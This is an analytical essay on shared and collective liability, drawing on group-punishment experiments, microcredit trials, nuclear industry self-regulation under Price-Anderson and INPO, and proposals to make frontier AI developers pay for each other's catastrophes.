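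Arlen's objection applies to monitoring, investigation and reporting, which produce information that can hurt the firm, but not to every safety measure. A better lock on a drugs warehouse makes theft harder without making the authorities more likely to discover a theft. Strict liability, under which the firm pays however careful it was, gives it good reason to buy the lock. A company under strict liability might therefore spend generously on locks but be reluctant to install cameras.

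Threats to report offences are also hard to make credible. A firm can warn its staff that it will investigate every suspected offence and report what it finds, but once an offence has happened, reporting it only exposes the firm to a fine, and employees know this. A member of a liable group who threatens to report a careless peer has the same problem.

Arlen's argument also applies to firms that audit each other. Suppose an audit halves the chance of an incident at another firm but leaves documents that raise the chance of outside detection from 0.3 to 0.6. The auditing firm's expected penalty does not change, but it has paid for the audit, so it would have done better to send advice without asking questions.

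The United States tried to correct these incentives in 1991, when new sentencing guidelines offered lower fines to companies that ran effective compliance programmes, reported their own offences or cooperated with investigators. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, considers the reductions too small. The percentage reductions were smallest for large firms whose managers had committed the crime, and such crimes are among the hardest for the government to detect without help.

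Arlen cites a finding that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. This is consistent with companies looking no harder than they used to, but duration is an imperfect measure of how hard they looked. A company that searched more thoroughly might stop some crimes early and also uncover old ones that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and the old ones would raise the average duration. The Department of Justice evidently wanted stronger incentives too. From 1999 it encouraged prosecutors to consider not charging companies that policed themselves well, which was worth far more to a company than a smaller fine.

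## What experiments and field studies show about punishing groups

The effect of the 1991 guidelines is hard to judge because nobody can count the corporate crimes that American companies never uncovered. In a laboratory, the experimenter can count every offence. Chapkovski (2021) used this advantage in *Strike one hundred to educate one* to compare a group sanction with an individual one.

Chapkovski recruited 108 students at Columbia University and put them in anonymous groups of three for 15 rounds. Each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token earned half a token for every member, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each student could earn more by contributing nothing. A computer checked the group in one round out of three, on average. Under individual sanctions, a student who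 had contributed ten tokens or fewer lost seven. Under the group sanction, all three students lost seven if any of them had contributed ten or fewer. In some groups, students could also spend their own tokens to reduce another member's earnings.

| | Individual sanction | Group sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, members cannot punish each other | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Average contribution, members can punish each other | 11.35 | 10.03 |
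| Contributions below the threshold, members cannot punish each other | 47% | 51% |
| Contributions below the threshold, members can punish each other | 31% | 36% |

Levinson's theory implies that a group sanction should work best where members can discipline one another. But in the groups where they could, students contributed less under the group sanction than under the individual one. Chapkovski's test suggests this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test appears to treat each student's 15 choices as independent. In a regression that allows for differences between students, the group sanction lowers contributions by 0.7 tokens, with a standard error of 1.2. So the group sanction had no visible benefit, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

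The fine was also too small to make a selfish student contribute. Raising a contribution from 0 to 11 tokens cost the student 5.5 tokens on balance and avoided an expected fine of only 2.3 tokens. A heavier fine might have produced a different result. The computer detected every shortfall it checked for, and students had no way to report or shield a culprit, so the experiment measured only conduct.

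Students may resent a rule that outsiders impose on them, and in Chapkovski's survey a clear majority called the group sanction unfair. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, Mohlin, Duell and colleagues (2023) let group members commit in advance to a collective punishment if the group missed a target. Members cooperated more than they did without punishment. Everyone could see the group's total output, so again there was nothing to hide from the authority.

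### Group punishment and lying

Group punishment did better in larger experiments on lying. Schild, in *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few*, describes four in which participants privately write down a number, see a random number on the screen and earn money by saying that the two match. The experimenters know how often a true match should occur, so they can estimate how many people lied but can't tell who did. The threat of punishing everyone cut dishonesty by roughly 40 per cent. The project, which also included two surveys on pandemic rules, covered 11,020 people in three countries, according to *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*.

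That comparison shows that group punishment deters better than no punishment. Zickfeld, Tønnesen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also deters better than punishing the culprit alone. In *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty*, 702 people in Britain played a tax game for five rounds. A 30 per cent chance of an audit raised compliance by 14.2 percentage points. When an audit that caught a cheat cost the whole group money, compliance was 5.6 points higher than when only the cheat paid. The effect is small and conflicts with Chapkovski's result. The players could not communicate, so they had no way to plan a joint lie (Aarhus University, *Punishing the whole group*).

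It is unclear whether the fine itself is what reduces lying. Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues, in *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, gave 1,556 people the number-matching game in three versions. Some faced no punishment. Others knew that everyone would lose money if lying in the group passed a certain level. The rest were told only that lying should stay below that level. The collective threat reduced lying, but the plain statement reduced it more. Xiao and colleagues suspect that when a fine is too small to outweigh the gain from lying, people start to weigh one against the other, which partly undermines the effect of telling them what others expect.

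Calculation may also explain the one experiment in which a threat clearly backfired. In *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task*, 49 economics students in Israel each rolled a die in private and reported the result, having been promised 10 shekels per dot. Honest reports should average about 3.5, but theirs averaged 4.18. The experimenters then cancelled the payments and asked for another roll. If the new average exceeded 3.5, they warned, they would fine everyone the difference, except students who reported a one. The average rose to 5.02, and the share of students reporting a six went from 30 to 55 per cent. In another class of 57 students, who repeated the task without a threat, the average rose only from 4.21 to 4.35.

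A student who added one dot gained 10 shekels and raised his own fine by about a fifth of a shekel, because the class shared the cost of the lie. An honest student who expected others to lie would pay for their lies and get nothing, so it made sense to lie too. But only one class faced the threat, and the two classes played five months apart, so the result deserves much less weight than four preregistered experiments.

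In all these lying games, players could not see each other's dice, so they could not inform on each other. The results therefore show how a group penalty affects a person's own honesty, but not whether colleagues would turn each other in.

### When workers can own up

*The Honesty Penalty* (2026), by the Amsterdam economists Sloof, Tait and van de Ven, tested reporting more directly. The experiment put 264 people in teams of one manager and two workers. The workers did simple but error-prone tasks, and each learned privately whether they had made a mistake and could disclose or hide it. The manager then chose between an ambitious project, which paid each person €10 or €20 if it succeeded and €2 if it failed, and a safe one that paid €4. The ambitious project always failed if either worker had made a mistake. It also failed one time in five when neither had, so a failure did not prove that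 a worker had hidden a mistake. Afterwards the manager could deduct up to €2 in total from the two workers' pay.

Workers hid 34 per cent of their mistakes, which lowered everyone's earnings. Members of a team that concealed a mistake earned €2.17 on average, compared with €3.88 in teams where someone disclosed one.

Managers rewarded honesty by punishing the team as a whole less. They deducted €0.84 in total when nobody had disclosed a mistake and the ambitious project failed, and €0.60 when a worker had disclosed one and they had chosen the safe project. But when only one worker disclosed a mistake, that worker bore about 85 per cent of the punishment. Among workers who had made a mistake, the only one to disclose it lost €0.54 on average, while one who kept quiet when a colleague disclosed lost €0.09. Reducing the punishment for the whole group can therefore still leave the person who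 disclosed worse off than those who kept quiet.

The penalty for honesty averaged €0.18, far less than the €2 that a disclosure could save each member of the team. Workers often kept silent even though it cost them money, so the reporting inequality in the previous section, which predicts silence when it is cheaper, does not explain their behaviour. Sloof and colleagues suggest that they wanted to look competent. When the economists raised the maximum deduction to €12 for 144 new participants, workers hid 43 per cent of their mistakes, though the increase could be due to chance. The average penalty for honesty was no longer distinguishable from zero. In both experiments, hiding became more common with practice, rising from roughly 30 per cent in the first round of a block to 45 per cent in the last.

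This experiment measured reporting directly, but managers chose whom to punish, so there was no automatic group fine, and workers could disclose only their own mistakes. A survey of American civil servants offers some evidence on reporting other people. According to Carnegie Mellon University, researchers studied nearly 3,000 federal employees who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee. In close-knit groups, employees were less likely to report one of their own and more likely to report an outsider. No group sanction was involved, and close-knit offices may differ from others in many ways. But the pattern raises doubts about the theory of delegated policing, which relies on close ties for information.

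### Loans with and without a group guarantee

Microcredit provides the best field evidence on group liability, because a bank can choose at random which borrowers must answer for each other's loans. In *Group versus Individual Liability* (2014), economists Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan report two trials in the Philippines. In one, the bank removed the group guarantee from existing lending groups, so each borrower was liable only for their own loan. In the other, it randomly assigned villages to group or individual loans from the start. Borrowers under both rules met every week.

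Default did not increase without the group guarantee, in the short or long run. After three years, existing groups that had switched to individual liability were larger than those that had not. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, estimates that the groups that switched were 13.7 percentage points, or 37 per cent, less likely to close. This implies that about 37 per cent of groups closed under group liability and 23 per cent under individual liability. But in new areas, the bank's officers were less willing to open groups without the guarantee, even though defaults had not risen.

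So making neighbours liable for each other's loans did little to increase repayment, and it may have driven away some reliable borrowers who did not want to pay for others. But borrowers who missed a payment still had to face their neighbours at the weekly meetings, and embarrassment may have led to the repayment that economists had credited to the guarantee. The trials measured whether borrowers repaid, so they cannot show what borrowers would have done if the bank could have learned of a default only from one of them.

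### Bonuses that depend on nobody getting hurt

A workplace injury is easier to hide than a missed loan payment. Suppose ten workers will each receive $200 if nobody on the crew reports an injury this quarter, and one of them sprains her wrist on the job. If she reports it, she loses $200, her colleagues lose another $1,800 between them, and they will all know whom to blame. She may well tell the supervisor that she hurt it at home.

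American employers have used such schemes widely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, estimated from a 2010 survey that a quarter of manufacturers had safety incentive programmes. According to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012), about 22 per cent of manufacturers had rate-based programmes, which reward workers for low rates of reported injuries, and 14 per cent had behaviour-based ones, which reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement. Some firms evidently had both. Almost 70 per cent of manufacturers also had demerit systems that disciplined workers for unsafe behaviour, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says*.

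There is limited evidence that these bonuses suppress injury reports, despite their reputation for doing so. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), GAO found little research on the question and relied partly on experts, several of whom saw a link between certain programmes and workers' willingness to report. The bonuses plausibly discourage reporting, but GAO could not say how many injuries went unreported because of them.

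The effect of a bonus scheme is hard to judge partly because the employer's own records cannot show whether it prevented injuries or discouraged workers from reporting them. A scheme that halves recorded injuries could have done either. In the invented figures below, the records look the same in both cases.

| | Before the bonus | Work becomes safer | Workers keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries that happen | 40 | 20 | 40 |
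| Share that workers report | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Injuries on record | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Injuries that need a hospital | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The bottom row separates the two cases because a worker with a crushed hand goes to hospital even if that means losing the bonus. An investigator could also use insurance claims, anonymous surveys or surprise inspections. The measure must not depend on the same people's willingness to speak to their employer. It must also cover similar accidents, because a firm might prevent many cuts and sprains without making a boiler explosion any less likely. With numbers as small as three and six, an investigator would need several years of data or many similar workplaces.

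The lying experiments had such a measure because the experimenters knew what average honest reports of the dice rolls should produce. They could therefore tell a change in reporting from a change in the rolls themselves.

In 2012, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) preferred to reward workers for providing safety information. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists OSHA's suggestions, which included incentives for identifying hazards or helping to investigate injuries and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). OSHA also suggested T-shirts for safety committee members and a party when everyone had finished safety training. A worker would lose none of these rewards by reporting a sprained wrist. If the scheme worked, however, recorded hazards would probably increase at first, and a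 manager who treated the records as a safety score would think safety was getting worse.

### What the surgical team said

In *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a patient woke from an appendectomy with pain in his right shoulder, and the arm became paralysed. The Supreme Court of California held in 1944 that the doctors and nurses who had controlled his body or the instruments that might have hurt him could be called upon to explain their conduct. It relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily does not happen without it.

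If the staff were protecting a colleague, none of them broke ranks at the retrial, which had no jury. Every defendant testified except the hospital's owner, who had not attended the patient, and they all said they had seen nothing happen while they were present that could have caused the injury. The California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949) records that the patient's medical experts and an independent expert attributed his condition to a physical injury, while the defendants' experts attributed it to an infection. The trial judge accepted that the cause was a physical injury and found against all the defendants, and the appeal court upheld the judgment.

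Under this threat, all the defendants paid, but none named who was responsible. This fits Dillbary's argument that shared liability can encourage silence, but the defendants may also not have known what had happened. The trial judge allowed for that possibility, remarking that even if the explanations were honest, something had happened during the operation that the staff "did not appreciate". The way an unconscious patient's arm lies can damage a nerve without anyone noticing. Liability cannot draw out information that nobody has, and an outsider who hears six people deny everything cannot tell whether they are hiding something or don't know.

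### From small teams to large companies

A student rolling a die decides alone whether to lie, but in a large company the engineer who notices a fault, the manager who hears about it and the lawyer who decides whether to tell a regulator may be three people with different things to lose. Any of them can fail to pass the information on. Sloof and colleagues quote the panel that reviewed BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion of 2005. Many workers there believed that some incidents and near misses went unreported, partly from "fear of being blamed or retaliated against". Even a rule that gave BP every reason to report would not have brought out incidents that its managers never heard about.

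Companies may also respond less to the feelings that seem to make group punishment work on individuals. In Schild's experiments, people who scored higher on emotionality reacted more strongly to the threat of collective punishment, perhaps because they worried about hurting others. A company's directors may worry less about hurting a competitor, and they can pay lawyers to estimate the chance of discovery. The reporting inequality therefore probably describes directors better than it does the students.

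The effect of collective punishment depends partly on group size. In the Israeli class of 49, the fine for each lie was spread too thinly to deter a liar much. In an experiment by the economist Marie Claire Villeval and others, small groups triggered a collective sanction less often than large ones. An industry with five big companies is a small group by this standard, and each company would have good reason to care what the other four did. But the companies could also organise against the regulator, which the anonymous players in these games could not do.

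The laboratory experiments used small sums, and there is little evidence on how larger ones would affect behaviour. When Sloof and colleagues raised the prize for a successful project from €8 to €40, the share of mistakes that workers hid barely changed, from 42 to 44 per cent. But a €40 prize is a poor guide to how a company would respond to a liability that could bankrupt it. The owners of American nuclear reactors, who must help pay for each other's accidents, are a much closer comparison.

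## The nuclear industry, where reactor owners pay for each other's accidents

If a reactor in Georgia did enough damage to people nearby, the owner of a reactor in Arizona would have to help pay. Congress introduced this rule in 1975, when it amended the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. American nuclear power is therefore a rare case in which large companies, rather than students in dice experiments, have shared liability for decades.

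Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act* that Congress wanted to have money ready for victims and to reassure private companies that feared enormous claims. Congress was not trying to make the owners police each other, but if Levinson's theory is right, owners who must pay for each other's accidents should start to watch each other anyway.

### Who pays after an accident

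The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in 2025 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, explains where the money for victims would come from. Each reactor site buys $500 million of insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year for it.

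If the damage to the public exceeds $500 million, the other owners start to pay. Owners owe an equal share of the excess for each reactor of 100 megawatts or more, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). This share is called a retrospective premium because it is paid after the accident. The NRC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) set the maximum at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24,714,000 due in any one year. The pool has 95 reactors, including San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which no longer operates but whose owner would still have to pay.

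The retrospective premiums can raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that this may not be enough, owners owe up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million, for each reactor. After that they owe nothing more, and Congress has to decide whether the victims need further relief.

Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. The site's insurance covers the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $4.5 billion equally per reactor. A company that owns two reactors on the other side of the country owes about $47.4 million for each, or $94.7 million in all, which it pays over two years because of the annual limit.

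| Damage to the public | Each reactor owes | A company with two uninvolved reactors owes |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $47.4 million | $94.7 million |
| $15 billion | $152.6 million | $305.3 million |
| $30 billion | $165.9 million | $331.9 million |

In the last row, the owners have reached the cap, and nearly $14 billion of the damage has no payer.

The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same retrospective premium as every other owner. In the $5 billion accident it would pay one ninety-fifth of the excess, which is an extreme form of the dilution Dillbary describes. It would also lose a reactor and have to clean up a contaminated site, which are much stronger reasons to be careful than the premium.

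Splitting the cost among many reactors also gives each owner less reason to watch other plants. Suppose a badly run plant has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing the $5 billion accident. The expected cost to each of the other 94 reactors is then about $47,400 a year. A programme that halved the risk would save each of them $23,700 a year, which would not pay an inspector's salary. Together they would save about $2.2 million, enough for a small team. So an owner with one reactor would not send inspectors to a careless plant, but the owners together might well set up an inspectorate. A company with twenty reactors would have a much stronger interest in sending inspectors than a company with one.

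Price-Anderson also gives owners very little reason to hide anything to protect each other. Nobody can conceal an accident that has done more than $500 million of damage outside the plant. Owners owe the premium only when the public has suffered large losses, so reporting a near miss costs the other owners nothing. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence on whether shared liability makes companies watch each other, but poor evidence on whether they would report small incidents that trigger a penalty for all.

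### Four years without a watchdog

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The site's insurers had $140 million available. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses, reimbursed lost wages and later settled a class action by residents. The insurers had paid about $71 million by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, according to the NRC. That was about half of the available insurance, so the other reactor owners never owed a retrospective premium.

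Reactor owners nevertheless responded to the Three Mile Island accident by setting up a common inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that they had shared liability since 1975 but created no effective body to police themselves until after the accident. Trout attributes the delay partly to timing, because owners pay the retrospective premium only after someone has an accident. A company that may owe $47 million at some unknown date can easily put off dealing with the risk.

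Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and the argument favours insurers, who collect premiums in advance. But the dates fit the argument. Shared liability alone produced no effective watchdog in four years. An accident then led to one, and the other owners paid nothing for that accident under the shared liability rule.

Four years is a short test, though. The owners had not yet seen a serious accident at a commercial American reactor, and many may have believed that one would never happen. After 1979 they knew that one could, and that they might have to help pay for a worse one. Shared liability may have made them more willing to pay for INPO, even though it had not been enough to make them start it.

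Reactor owners had more to fear from the public. Joseph Rees, a professor at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, called his 1996 book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other* because one operator's accident could ruin the rest. Trout, who relies on Rees for much of this history, writes that the accident caused a public and regulatory backlash that hurt profits and slowed the building of new plants. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. This too is a group sanction, although no statute prescribes it. It has no cap, and a company that cannot run its reactors for several years could easily lose more than $158 million on each.

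### Inspections, grades and an insurer

INPO sends teams to inspect plants, collects good practices, does research and gives each operator a report card with recommendations. Its records from Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that became notorious in 1987, show how the inspections worked. After each one, the team presented its findings to the company's chief executive at an "exit meeting". INPO also graded the plant overall, with 5 the lowest grade. A plant with a poor grade received extra visits and had its next full inspection sooner.

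INPO relies mainly on peer pressure. A chief executive who hears that his plant is among the worst in the country knows that executives at other companies take such grades seriously. When Peach Bottom was in trouble, executives from two other utilities joined an INPO team's visit to the company's headquarters, and a panel of five people from the industry advised on its recovery plan.

Insurance makes it hard for an operator to ignore INPO or to leave it. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to insure the cost of stabilising and cleaning up their own sites, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. The only company that sells this insurance is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders. NEIL insures only members of INPO, and it uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. INPO membership is voluntary, but an operator that left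 would lose its NEIL policy and would then struggle to meet a condition of its licence.

The link also creates a second kind of shared liability, because the members of a mutual insurer ultimately bear each other's insured losses. But they pay in advance, and a badly run plant may pay more, whereas a retrospective premium is the same for the best and worst operators.

Insurance alone had not been enough. American Nuclear Insurers covered the operators before 1979 and had the same reason to worry about accidents. It now inspects plants and adds surcharges for bad ones. Trout concludes that a mutual is better than an ordinary insurer at getting an industry to act together. That is plausible, but NEIL, INPO and the requirement for on-site insurance all followed the same accident, so comparing the years before and after it can't separate their effects.

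The industry's safety record improved. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study for a federal commission, found that the average radiation dose among exposed nuclear plant workers had fallen by more than 90 per cent since the accident. It also found that performance varied between plants and that serious events continued, including a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. Worker doses are at best an indirect measure of meltdown risk. The NRC was also active throughout this period, so the improvement cannot be attributed to INPO alone.

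### A lawsuit settled and a letter passed on

Two episodes in Trout's account seem to support opposite conclusions. The other owners helped keep failings hidden in one, while INPO exposed a member in the other.

The owner of Three Mile Island, General Public Utilities, sued the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, for $4 billion. According to Trout, damning information about the operator's practices and the manufacturer's quality control began to come out, and the companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) reports that the manufacturer agreed to rebates of up to $37 million on equipment and services over ten years, less than 1 per cent of the owner's claim.

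The settlement is certain, but the evidence for the pressure is weaker. Trout's source for the pressure is a February 1983 opinion article by Susan Stranahan in The Washington Post. The two companies also had their own reasons to stop, since every day of testimony risked embarrassing one or the other.

If the other owners wanted to hide the evidence, they acted too late. The NRC's staff reviewed the trial record to see whether it changed the agency's understanding of the accident, and their *Report of the Review of the Babcock and Wilcox* (1983) appeared about two months after the settlement. Plaine (1983), in *Review of GPU v. B&W Trial Transcript*, reports on a further review, which looked for anything that mattered to the decision on restarting the site's other reactor. Journalists also wrote about the failings. TMIA's *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*, a page by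 a local campaign group, quotes an April 1983 article in The American Lawyer, which reported that the plant's operations chief had let someone else take his licensing exam and that his bosses sent the result to the NRC after they knew about the cheating.

INPO repeatedly warned Philadelphia Electric, the owner of Peach Bottom, about the plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the warnings in a letter that the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant its lowest grade and called the plant's standards "unacceptably low". Pate wrote special letters, sent a team to check on progress and met the company's leaders privately. In late 1986 the grade rose one step.

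But six engineers from General Electric, not INPO, brought the worst of it to light. The company had hired them in late 1986, one for each shift, to make the control room more professional. They saw operators sleeping on duty and told the company's management. When that did not help, they told the NRC. The NRC confirmed that the sleeping was widespread, had gone on for some time and was known to shift supervisors, and on 31 March 1987 it ordered the plant to shut down. People interviewed later described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. In Pate's chronology, sleeping operators first appear in the entry for the shutdown.

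These engineers worked for a contractor outside the group of plant owners. They were close enough to see what was happening, but as outsiders they had weaker ties to the people they reported. The operators resented them and kept at least one away from the controls.

In January 1988, about nine months after the shutdown, Pate wrote to the company's board that the situation was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send copies of his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior officials at the NRC. Austin sent the NRC its copy on 29 January and wrote in a covering letter that Pate's letter raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned five days later, according to TMIA (2019).

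Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO engineered the dismissal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer by leaking damning information to the NRC. The correspondence shows that INPO acted more openly, asking the company itself to hand over the letter, which it did, though INPO may also have leaked something. Joseph Rhodes, a commissioner at the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988), wrote to the NRC's chairman that INPO had even requested public disclosure. But Pate's letter was marked private and confidential, and it proposed sharing the letter only with the board, the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator.

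| | Three Mile Island lawsuit, 1983 | Peach Bottom letter, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders already knew | There had been an accident, but new failings were emerging in court | Operators had slept on duty, and the NRC had closed the plant |
| Whom further disclosure would hurt | The operator, the manufacturer and the industry's reputation | Mainly the managers of one company |
| What the industry did | Other owners pressed for a settlement, according to Trout | INPO asked the company to send its findings to the NRC |
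| What the NRC received | The trial record, which its staff reviewed | The letter, within three weeks |

Both episodes are consistent with an industry trying to limit the damage to itself. In 1983, more testimony would have prolonged a scandal that was hurting every owner. In 1988, the scandal was already public, and the industry could limit the damage by showing that one company's managers were at fault. INPO behaved like a medieval village that hands over a known killer once the prince's men have found the body. Neither episode suggests that the other owners would have volunteered an incident that nobody outside the industry knew about.

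INPO probably also wanted to prevent an accident. Pate thought Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC without fixing the underlying problems, so a quiet restart could have led to an accident. The company had blamed its operators and spared its executives. According to a later NRC assessment, the company produced a comprehensive plan only in April 1988, after considerable prodding by the agency and other outside organisations.

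### Who gets to see the grades

INPO keeps its grades confidential. Defenders of this practice usually argue that operators talk more freely to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. A low grade, if published, could frighten investors, help opponents in court and bring in the NRC, so operators would fight over every grade and show the inspectors as little as possible. Confidentiality also lets INPO be blunt, as Pate was in his letters to Philadelphia Electric.

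The company was less frank in return, despite INPO's promise of secrecy. In November 1987, after two INPO visits had found serious problems, its senior managers told the industry panel that things were going well. In December it refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation. It let one INPO manager read them at its headquarters only after Pate telephoned and insisted. The interviews made a stack of paper about seven inches thick and described worse and more widespread misconduct than the company had admitted.

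People living near Peach Bottom could not learn from INPO that it had given the plant its lowest grade after an inspection fifteen months before the shutdown. They did not depend on INPO alone, because the NRC had its own inspectors and severely criticised the plant's management in a June 1986 report. But neither body had stopped the sleeping before the engineers spoke up.

NEIL knew more than the public because Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of insurance, had told INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL every inspection report on its reactors. This is a reasonable compromise, because the insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover without frightening people who live nearby. However, Pate's chronology mentions no action by NEIL, so the Peach Bottom case is not evidence that the arrangement worked.

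INPO's secrecy also makes its success hard for outsiders to judge. Stoneturn Consultants praised the industry's self-regulation, but had to rely largely on documents because they could not arrange to speak to anybody at INPO in the eight weeks they had for their study. However, Trout cites research showing that American Nuclear Insurers' safety ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with an INPO safety index. This suggests that INPO measures something real, though all three could miss the same problems.

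Even disclosure to the regulator did not necessarily open a problem to public scrutiny. In 1988, petitioners asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for wider hearings on the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The NRC replied that it did not need formal hearings to explore the origins of the plant's problems, partly because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had by then reported on them.

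### Which pressures the AI industry shares

The retrospective premium looks like the weakest of the pressures on reactor owners, since it had not led them to create a body like INPO on its own. It may have helped keep INPO going, but the record contains no clear sign of that. AI developers have no equivalent premium, although several proposals would create one.

The evidence for shared reputation is better, because the owners organised after an accident that damaged their reputation but cost them no retrospective premiums. Shared reputation would also explain the pressure to settle in 1983, if that pressure was real. Trout thinks AI developers share a reputation too, because a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. But they compete much harder than the utilities did, so a developer that shares a safety method may be helping a rival overtake it. Most American utilities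 in 1979 had regional monopolies, so a company lost few customers by helping another run its reactors well.

NEIL's conditions probably explain why operators stay in INPO and let its inspectors in. Those conditions work because the NRC requires on-site insurance and only one company sells it. That combination doesn't exist for AI developers. When Trout wrote in late 2025, the available AI insurance covered small and medium-sized product failures, not catastrophes, and the developers' own safety association, the Frontier Model Forum, had "a very long way to go" before it resembled INPO.

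At Peach Bottom the decisive pressure came from the NRC. INPO had warned the company for more than two years, but the company's managers argued, reorganised and carried on. The NRC closed the plant within weeks of confirming that operators were asleep. Even the engineers' report mattered only because they could take it to someone with the power to close the plant. Trout, drawing on Rees, notes that the threat of tougher regulation keeps the industry policing itself. No American agency licenses AI developers as the NRC licenses reactors, so an AI version of INPO could give a developer its lowest grade, but there would be no equivalent regulator to order a shutdown.

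## Proposals to make AI developers pay for each other's failures

None of the plans to make AI developers pay for each other's disasters has become law. They are a law student's proposal for a guaranty scheme, a campaign group's two model bills for American states, and two designs for industry insurance. The closest law is a European directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026. It can make companies that contributed to the same defective product pay for one another, but not for their rivals.

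A near miss at one American reactor costs the other owners nothing. A near miss at an AI developer might cost someone money, depending on what triggers payment under each plan and how the payers divide the bill.

### A guaranty fund for AI disasters

When an American insurance company goes bankrupt, the other insurers in the state help pay its customers' claims through a guaranty association. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar rule for frontier AI firms, the companies that build the most capable models. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest.

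Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, mainly wants to solve the judgment-proof problem. A firm with $24 billion loses everything in a $24 billion disaster and can lose no more in a $16 trillion one, which is one estimate of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. The firm therefore has no financial reason to guard against the larger disaster more carefully than the smaller one, and the victims bear whatever it cannot pay. Competition makes this worse because a firm that moves money and computers from building models to making them safe may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Friedman also thinks regulators are too slow and know too little to keep up.

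Suppose four firms build frontier models, and firm D causes a disaster that does $60 billion of damage but has only $24 billion to pay for it. Under ordinary liability, the victims would receive no compensation for the other $36 billion. Under shared residual liability, firms A, B and C would split that $36 billion according to how risky each firm is. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the number of parameters in a firm's models and its revenue from AI products. The figures below are invented and weight computing power and revenue equally.

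| Firm | Share of the payers' computing power | Share of their AI revenue | Average | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 55% | $19.8 billion |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | $10.8 billion |
| C | 20% | 10% | 15% | $5.4 billion |

These sums give the firms a much stronger reason to watch each other than reactor owners have. If D had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing its disaster, the expected cost to A would be $19.8 million a year, compared with about $47,400 for each reactor in the nuclear example. Halving the risk at D would save A an expected $9.9 million a year, enough to pay for many inspectors.

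Friedman expects the firms to do more than inspect. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or insure each other through a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms do. They might also share alignment tools, software that detects and limits dangerous behaviour by AI systems. A firm that invents such a tool cannot easily profit from it, because rivals can copy it. But if the tool made D safer, A would gain by giving it away. Friedman would add an exemption from antitrust law in case the courts treated such agreements as collusion.

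The arrangement raises the limit on what victims can recover but does not remove it. If C could not pay its $5.4 billion, somebody else would have to, and no group of AI firms could pay for a loss of $16 trillion. The burden would also fall unevenly. A conglomerate with hundreds of billions of dollars would seldom run out of money, so its rivals would seldom have to pay for its failures, but it would pay a large share whenever a start-up failed. It would have good reason to watch start-ups closely, or to support rules that kept them out of the market.

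Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. A, B and C owe nothing until a court has found D liable, so if victims can rarely win that first case, the other firms are unlikely to have to pay.

A near miss leaves no damage to pay for, so reporting one would not trigger a payment. It also would not change a firm's share of later payments, as long as the formula used only computing power, parameters and revenue. But Friedman wants shares to reflect riskiness, and an administrator trying to measure riskiness better would probably count past incidents. A firm that reported a near miss would then owe more the next time a rival failed, and the other payers would owe less.

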